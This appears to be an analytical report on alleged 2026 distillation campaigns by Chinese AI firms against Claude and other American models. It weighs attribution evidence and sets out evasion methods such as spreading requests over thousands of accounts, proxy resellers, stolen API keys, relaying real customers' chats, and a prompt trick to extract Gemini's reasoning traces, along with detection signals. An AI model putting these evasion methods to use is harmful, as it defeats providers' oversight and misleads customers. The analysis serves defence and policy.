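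A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on a model's outputs was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be reused. Once a team has a good answer to a hard question, it can train any number of models on that answer.

Reuters notes that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, that it can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and that it doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way of making AI cheap enough for factories. They don't tell companies to copy American models, and a company could follow the advice by distilling a Chinese model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

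The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, since many of the documents are the developers' own descriptions of their work. It doesn't measure how much of any model's ability came from the outputs of American models. The papers that Reuters described in detail used OpenAI models that were well behind the frontier by the end of 2026. OpenAI does not list China as a supported country, but the papers don't show how the researchers got access to its models, so we can't tell from them which customer checks failed.

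### What the student must already have

People who follow Chinese AI disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with US ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, which also included engineering and data. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

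*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation mostly provides a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the student model's own attempts. Without American models, Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, much as American companies pay experts now, but this would be slower and more expensive. The developer adds that DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model by reinforcement learning without borrowed examples, though less efficiently. Zyphra itself distils other companies' models, so the developer knows how the practice works but also has an interest in playing it down.

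Lambert agrees that a lot of work follows the first fine-tuning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers. If he is right, barring a company from the newest American model might not take away its best source of training data.

Epoch AI's estimate falls between these views. It thinks distillation could let a company get close to frontier abilities with several times less computing power, and with far less for a narrow skill, but doubts this would make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, but the experiments are consistent with that conclusion.

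Style and format are easy to copy. Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and code also transfers well, because developers can check the answers and the student model can apply the method to new problems. Facts are harder to copy because the developer has to ask the teacher about them one by one. Very small students fail to learn much of what a large teacher can do, and the students that came close to a strong reasoning model had already gone through extensive pretraining. A company that wants to match the teacher across many fields also needs its own reinforcement learning and the chips to run it.

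Access restrictions are therefore weakest against the companies that governments worry about most, which already have strong models and good engineers. The amount of data a copier needs also affects whether a provider could notice the copying. Copying a broad range of abilities takes hundreds of thousands of answers or more, which should stand out in usage logs unless the customer spreads the requests over many accounts. The s1 researchers trained on only a thousand traces, but they collected about 59,000 to choose from. A copier who already had a good list of questions could make only a thousand requests, which would be much harder to notice.

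## The February 2026 case against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of spreading requests to Claude over thousands of accounts to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. That is an average of just under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks, so a provider that looked at each account separately would miss most of them. Anthropic had to link the accounts to one another and then work out who was behind them.

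| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that operate a computer | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
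| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing compared with its public product roadmap |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, accounts for about 1 percent.

Anthropic's regional rules exclude all three companies, but Anthropic says they gained access to its models through proxy resellers. When Anthropic closed one of a reseller's accounts, a new one replaced it.

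### Finding accounts that belong together

Anthropic says the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. A shared payment method is good evidence that one person or company paid for several accounts. Synchronised requests suggest a single program was dividing work among the accounts. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which lets a customer send more requests in total without any single account attracting attention.

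However, a proxy reseller can produce the same signs even if its customers are unrelated. It pays for many accounts and distributes incoming requests among them, like most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Payment and timing can therefore show that one party controls a group of accounts, but that party may be the reseller.

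Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Repetition alone is weak evidence, because a firm that sells a data-analysis tool may put the same instruction before every question its users ask. Some of the DeepSeek prompts are harder to explain as ordinary use. They asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Someone training a reasoning model needs large numbers of such explanations, but few other customers do. Other prompts asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic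 thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, told CNBC that the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry", as TechInformed reports. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, warned in her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many methods of stopping distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers. Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate, so nobody outside the company knows how many ordinary accounts its detection systems flagged along with the 24,000.

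### Google's campaign without a culprit

A provider can detect and block this kind of activity without knowing who is responsible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini models. The prompts said that the language of the model's "thinking content" must match the language of the user's question, in an attempt to get its full reasoning trace instead of the usual summary.

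Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. The campaign was about two-thirds the size of the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

Google did not name a company or country as the source of this campaign, and said such attempts came from researchers and private companies around the world. Toner and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute nevertheless cited the report to Congress as an example of American companies accusing Chinese ones. Mahmood's *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) lists Google among the accusers. Google's report supports the claim that people try to copy American models on a large scale, but it is not evidence against any of the three companies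 Anthropic named.

### From a group of accounts to a company

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence". One of its methods was to compare network addresses. Requests from addresses registered to Moonshot would be strong evidence against Moonshot. But a customer who uses a proxy normally appears under the proxy's address, and finding many accounts behind one rented server would show only that they share an operator. Anthropic did not say which kind of match it found or what its "infrastructure indicators" were, though that term usually refers to things like servers and internet domains.

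Request metadata is the information that comes with a request apart from its text, such as the time, the API key and the software used. It is the most important evidence in the disclosure because Anthropic used it to identify individual people. The company did not say which fields identified them, but an engineer's software might, for instance, have sent a user name that he also uses on a public code-sharing site.

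Such a match could still mislead. Someone could have copied the name, or a Moonshot engineer could have bought Claude from a reseller for a personal project. A personal project could plausibly explain one account, but not a campaign of 3.4 million exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each averaged thousands of exchanges.

The reliability of the 3.4 million figure therefore depends partly on how many of those accounts contained a match. Suppose Anthropic recognised Moonshot employees in ten accounts and linked the other hundreds to them through payments and timing. The evidence of Moonshot's involvement would be strong, but the figure would depend on the weaker links. If some of the linked accounts belonged to a reseller with other customers, the figure could include those customers' requests.

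In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is useful corroboration if they identified the same company from their own logs before hearing Anthropic's conclusion. If they saw only the same reseller's servers, they confirmed only the reseller's part. Anthropic did not say which companies these were or what they saw. Such reports have since become harder to keep independent. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

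Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Whoever controlled the requests could evidently redirect them quickly and wanted the newest model's answers. The switch would be stronger evidence of this if the same prompts continued on the new model, because a reseller's ordinary customers might also rush to try a new release. Anthropic does not report whether they did.

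Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. AI companies release models so often that a campaign will fall shortly before some launch by chance. Anthropic says it detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model in question, but it went public with the accusation only after the release. The release would have been a real test of the attribution if Anthropic had recorded beforehand which company it suspected and when it expected the launch.

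### OpenAI's memo on DeepSeek

Eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI wrote that "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid the source of requests. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said most of the distillation it saw came from China, with some from Russia.

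Mahmood quotes OpenAI as saying it saw similar activity from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. He also reports OpenAI's claim that copiers had moved beyond collecting training examples and were using its models to filter data and provide feedback in place of humans. Anthropic's description of DeepSeek using Claude as a grader is consistent with that claim.

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek for a year. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says that soon after the January 2025 launch of DeepSeek's R1 model, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

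The memo makes Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek more believable, because a second provider says it traced similar behaviour to DeepSeek's staff. But the memo concerns OpenAI's accounts and cannot show who used Claude. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, so its observations are not fully independent of OpenAI's. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo when Bloomberg asked, according to NDTV.

### Whether the answers trained a model

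Anthropic says the three companies extracted Claude's abilities "to improve their own models", but it cannot tell from its logs what happened to the answers after Claude sent them. A rival might have used some of them to compare its own model with Claude, or its engineers might have used Claude to write software. The second possibility matters most for Moonshot and MiniMax, because the abilities they allegedly targeted, coding and tool use, are also what ordinary programmers want from Claude. A coding agent can make dozens of requests to finish one task, so 13 million exchanges may represent far fewer tasks.

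Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought the DeepSeek traffic was too small to have had more than a negligible effect on the company's next model. He guessed that it came from a small team whose work most of DeepSeek didn't know about. The s1 experiment showed that a small dataset can be useful, but the model it trained had not yet learned to reason at length. DeepSeek already had R1, so it had less to gain.

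Lambert took the other two campaigns more seriously. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, and he thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax implies fewer than 8,000 tokens per exchange. The estimates differ because Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not the number of tokens, which a provider needs to know to bill its customers.

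Toner told the Senate that there is "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation, but that public information does not show how much it has helped them. Mahmood suggested that the steady gap of a few months between American and Chinese models is a sign of copying, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. That argument is weak, because companies that have fewer chips and learn from published American research could also stay a few months behind. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

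### The accuser's interests and the companies' silence

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It said that collecting and using answers on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation. The day after the disclosure, a House subcommittee discussed chip sales to China, according to TechInformed. The article also cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, who suggested that Anthropic may have gone public partly to build a case against letting Chinese companies buy more chips.

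These interests are a reason to want the evidence checked, though they don't make the accusation false. Anthropic released no logs that would allow such a check. It said it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a summary of its conclusions. It did share technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Publishing the full evidence would have taught copiers which traces to remove and might have exposed other customers' requests.

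Many people mocked Anthropic's accusation. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. It also faced a case over scraping the discussion site Reddit. Elon Musk joked about the Chinese companies stealing what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers.

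The Fudan essay develops this into a charge of double standards, noting that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained models on GPT outputs without anyone calling it theft, and that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is a poor parallel because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 as an open model, so Cursor did not need false accounts to get it. The Stanford and Berkeley examples are closer, although Toner notes that the industry mostly accepts distillation by academics who are not building a competing product. These examples are relevant to what the rules should be and whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but they don't help establish who controlled the 24,000 accounts.

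The accused companies said nothing in the first days. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three for comment, and TechInformed reported that none had responded publicly or to the media by the time it published. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, had also not immediately answered Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. The Fudan essay, published in May, objects to the word "theft" and says Americans exaggerate how much distillation matters, but it does not dispute that the accounts existed. The companies' silence is not an admission, since they would have had trouble rebutting logs they had not seen.

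A lawsuit could have forced Anthropic to show its evidence and let the companies challenge it. The day after the disclosure, Lichtenberg wrote that Anthropic had not announced one. Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on breach of contract because, as TechInformed explains, an AI company probably doesn't own copyright in its model's outputs.

The US government can act on less evidence than a court would require. To put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. According to Just Security, the public record against the three companies appears to meet that standard.

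### What an outsider with the logs could have confirmed

Anthropic could have let an independent auditor examine its usage logs and customer records for the period of the campaigns. Toner described a similar arrangement for other sensitive information, with the auditor working in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

The auditor could have counted the accounts and exchanges and checked whether the accounts shared payment cards and sent synchronized requests. The auditor could also have used the logs to check whether nearly half of the traffic attributed to MiniMax moved to a new model within a day. If Anthropic had kept the text of the requests, the auditor could have read a sample and judged how many looked like the collection of training data. To find out how often Anthropic's detection systems make mistakes, the auditor would have needed a sample of accounts that the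 systems flagged and Anthropic later cleared.

The customer records would help an auditor test whether the accounts were fraudulent. Anthropic says the people who set up false accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. The auditor could ask a university whether a supposed student is enrolled there.

An auditor could only partly check Anthropic's attribution to a company. The auditor could repeat the comparison between request metadata and the public profiles of Moonshot's staff, and count how many accounts contained a direct match and how many Anthropic had added through weaker links. Confirming the other companies' reports would also require those companies' logs. Anthropic says the proxy networks also used third-party cloud platforms. If any of that traffic went through Amazon's Bedrock, where the developer cannot see prompts, the auditor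 would need Amazon's help. The auditor would also need a reseller's records to separate a laboratory's requests with certainty from those of the reseller's other customers.

The auditor could not have confirmed that any of the three companies trained a model on Claude's answers. That would have required inspecting the companies' training data or finding traces of Claude in their released models.

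## The Alibaba campaign and the records held by resellers

In a letter dated 10 June 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on its models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

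The September report also accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Some of these companies allegedly got Claude's answers through other people's conversations or accounts. In such cases, resellers and other intermediaries hold most of the records that would identify the real user.

### How busy each account was

Alibaba's requests allegedly included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before its final answer. Anthropic says Alibaba saved the results and used them to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider's logs don't normally show how customers use the answers they receive, but Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software for developing models. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a training program has to show it the program, which may be how Anthropic learned about the training.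 Anthropic says so explicitly only of SenseTime, which it accuses of using Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

The Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and Alibaba allegedly used more accounts over the full three months. The first of its two main pools alone contained nearly 5,000, which puts the average below about 31,000 exchanges per account. If most of the accounts in the June letter contributed to the same three-month total, the average falls to around 6,000, compared with about 670 in the February case. Dividing the total by only the 3,500 accounts active at the peak would overstate the average, at about 43,000.

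Daily use is a safer comparison, where Anthropic has published enough to calculate it.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February disclosure) | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not stated | Unknown (about 670 in total) |
| Alibaba (June letter) | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
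| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Moonshot, customer requests passed to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |

At the peak, an average Alibaba account sent more requests in one day than an average February account sent in its whole campaign. It sent one every 100 seconds, day and night. A provider can notice that rate on an individual subscription without linking the account to others. The same rate would mean little on a business account that serves thousands of people.

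The first pool of accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who was behind it. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool.

The June and September totals are also hard to reconcile. The June total averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, the campaign must have averaged about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach 151 million. Either the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic had found it, which would be a failure of enforcement, or Anthropic later attributed older traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June, which would be a failure of detection. Only someone with access to the logs could tell which happened.

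Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to separate the companies' traffic. Alibaba's fixed instruction would have helped, provided Anthropic still had the text of the requests.

### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Moonshot and DeepSeek face a different allegation. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded questions from its Kimi customers to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. It says Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its models. This would have given Moonshot training examples based on real customer questions, while giving customers answers from a stronger model.

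Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Anthropic does not break down either total, so the share that came from live customers is unknown.

DeepSeek allegedly chose customers who reached its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. These customers' requests would be particularly hard to pick out, because a request Claude Code generated for DeepSeek would look much like one it generated for Claude.

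Jayaprakash (2026), reporting for Reuters, contrasts these live conversations with bulk queries. Repeated prompts had helped expose the February accounts, but real customers ask about different things in different languages, correct themselves and stop to sleep. Moonshot's relayed requests averaged about six per account per day across 5,380 accounts, fewer than many office workers send. The remaining signs Anthropic could detect were mostly in the accounts themselves, such as false identities and shared infrastructure, and in conversations that mentioned Kimi or DeepSeek.

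The content also showed who some of the customers were. Anthropic thinks one Moonshot customer, who uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked Kimi whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally, was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. If these accounts are right, people whom almost any American restriction would exclude used Claude without trying to, and no identity check could have stopped them because they never asked Anthropic for access.

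Outsiders could have tested part of this allegation at the time with Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting method. It might have shown that answers presented as Kimi's came from Claude, but not whether Moonshot kept copies.

Xiaomi allegedly did something similar with saved sessions. It answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Many of the sessions came from model-routing services that Americans and Europeans commonly use, and they contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to collect more of them. Its evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, but the timing would also fit if Xiaomi had simply decided to use data it already had.

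### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made a similar accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic accuses all of these except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is weaker corroboration than independent findings would be, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities.

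The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a hedged claim that Beijing knew what the companies were doing, not that it ordered them to do it.

According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through the developers' own APIs, through cloud platforms, and through aggregators, which forward requests to many developers' models and hide information about the user. The companies also used proxy resellers, known in China as transfer stations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one route, the requests moved automatically to another.

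The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the main warning signs:

- use around the clock, with no idle periods or normal human variation
- an unusual ratio between subscription use and API use
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
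- coordinated behaviour across a group of accounts
- sudden changes in the data that identifies a user
- an individual subscription that handles as much traffic as a large company

Alibaba's accounts at their peak would probably have set off several of these. Moonshot's relay might have set off only the one for coordinated accounts. Some legitimate customers would set them off too, since a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight also sends requests around the clock. The agencies also suggest quietly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, which makes a false alarm more harmful to the customer.

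The advisory is less reliable on which models the companies copied. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 (ITPro, *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025*, 2026), and eight of the twelve models came out later, so DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 on them. The eight include Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the alleged distillation period.

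The agencies may have meant "R1 and V3" to include later versions. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, so it could have used answers from Sonnet 4.5 to train V3.2. Even on that reading, the agencies' dates are wrong, and only models from the GPT-4 generation could have been sources for the original R1.

The agencies' argument about cost has the same problem. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the first V3, published in December 2024, before most of the listed models existed.

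The agencies also conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement. Scale alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much the companies' own reinforcement learning contributed. The agencies' figures are also loose, giving billions of tokens and millions of exchanges since late 2024 for all six companies and all the American models. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges in three months for Alibaba alone, which would be 151 billion tokens at a modest 1,000 tokens per exchange.

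The description of the routes remains credible despite these faults, because it agrees with what OpenAI, Anthropic and academic researchers have found. But the faults are a reason to look for other evidence before accepting any claim about a particular model, such as the agencies' statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5.

### How Alibaba and Beijing responded

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Alibaba,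 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory.

Alibaba has been willing to take the US government to court. It sued on 23 June after the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. That case concerns the listing, so it may not produce any evidence about Claude.

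China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory within a day. It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

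People don't need a false account to download an open Chinese model, but the ministry also disputes the American access rules. In the longer version of its statement, carried in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it accuses some American AI companies of abusing their market dominance through "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements. If a regulator or court accepted that argument, using a false account might seem less serious, though the user would still have lied about their identity.

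Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The objection has some force, especially after the mistakes about R1, but the ministry's denial was equally general and addressed no particular accounts. The denial also came a day before Anthropic published its claims about relayed conversations. Those claims might embarrass Beijing more than the distillation does, because they imply that Chinese companies sent police and military material to an American provider.

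### Who holds which record

Behind a single request to Claude there may be several businesses, each of which knows only its own customer.

| Business | What it is likely to hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Details of its direct customers, usage data, and the text where it keeps it | The people its customers serve |
| Cloud platform | The identity of the customer it bills, and on some services the text | That customer's own users |
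| Aggregator | Its customers' accounts and payments, the network address of each request, and the model it chose | Users further down the chain |
| Proxy reseller | Buyers' payments and contact details, and often saved conversations | Proof of who its buyers work for |
| AI company that relays its own customers' requests | Its customers' accounts, the conversations and its training data | Little that an investigator would need |

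Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 accounts from a developer's files and confirms each holder's name, country and owners. One account belongs to an aggregator in California with genuine papers and American owners. The aggregator sells access to the model to a reseller in Singapore, which resells it to a laboratory in Beijing. The developer passes the audit with no errors, even though the laboratory uses its model every day. To find the laboratory, the auditor would have to pick a request from the developer's logs, ask the aggregator which customer sent it, and then ask the reseller the same question. An honest aggregator can answer, but the reseller may have kept no records and has a commercial reason to protect its buyers.

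An audit of account holders can also miss resellers who use stolen API keys. Anthropic says proxy resellers often use keys stolen from legitimate companies. Checking such a company's identity will find nothing wrong, because its customer record is correct. The logs might show a jump in volume or a new network address, and the company may notice the bill.

Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it did not need to send the requests itself. The users had reached Claude through intermediaries that logged the exchanges and sold them. Some of those users may have been entitled to use Claude, so each request could have been permitted when Anthropic answered it. The sale came later, and the vendor and the buyer hold the records of it.

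MiniMax allegedly went further and became a reseller itself. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without disclosing its parent. Because the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations. That inference is plausible but weak by itself. A reseller might offer only American models because its customers can't buy them elsewhere. MiniMax controls the shell company's files, which could settle the question.

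Developers can lack records too. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where it doesn't sell Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-data-retention service, so Anthropic could not read the content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and the researchers kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. In another case, Anthropic found that one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic could examine those messages, so it was able to tell what one of the customers had been doing.

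A developer could require by contract that its resellers keep customer records and open them to an auditor. That would make the chain from California to Singapore easier to follow. It would not help with businesses that have no contract with the developer, including most transfer stations.

### Sharing evidence between companies

When a campaign uses several providers, each may see too little of it to become suspicious. The agencies therefore want AI developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare network addresses, internet domains, query volumes and timing. This could help in cases like the life-science platform, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so neither developer saw all of its activity. Anthropic says it shared what it found with the other affected laboratories.

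Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange information about distillation. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, in its June letter, asked Congress to make sharing easier because it thinks antitrust rules get in the way. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had written that the White House would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Writers at Lawfare, a legal and security publication, doubted that the plan would worry China's laboratories.

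Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree to refuse the same customer, that customer could accuse them of a boycott. Sharing query volumes is also risky, because they can reveal how much a rival's large customers buy. The companies can reduce the risk by sharing only technical evidence, such as which servers sent fraudulent traffic, and deciding separately whom to ban.

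Privacy law limits what developers can put in the exchange. European law can treat a network address as personal data, and the conversations that Xiaomi replayed contained names and email addresses. Passing full transcripts to other developers would spread information that Xiaomi's customers never knowingly gave even to Anthropic. Some evidence avoids this problem, such as Alibaba's fixed instruction, which need not contain any customer's data. Another developer could search its own logs for the same words.

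Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose an honest software firm rents a server that a proxy reseller used a month earlier. If the server's address is on a shared list, the firm could lose access to several developers' models in the same week and would have to appeal to each developer separately.

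## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: how much was copied, and what penalties followed

A provider can rarely tell from its logs what a customer did with its model's answers. But some of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test those models for signs that they were trained on another model's answers. Two such models are Moonshot's Kimi K3, which US officials say drew on Claude Fable 5, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic connects to a campaign to copy hacking skills.

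### Kimi K3 and the dates of Fable 5

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes it as the largest open language model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On several benchmarks, including coding, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that K3 scored 0 percent on a later test by Anthropic, in which a model has to take control of a vulnerable program.

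Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios also described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published its article. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, but they give no volume or dates.

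Moonshot could have had only limited time to copy Fable 5 before it launched K3. Anthropic sold Fable 5 from 9 June until the evening of 12 June, when it switched the model off in response to the Commerce Department's order, and again from 1 July. That left Moonshot less than four days in June and about two weeks in July.

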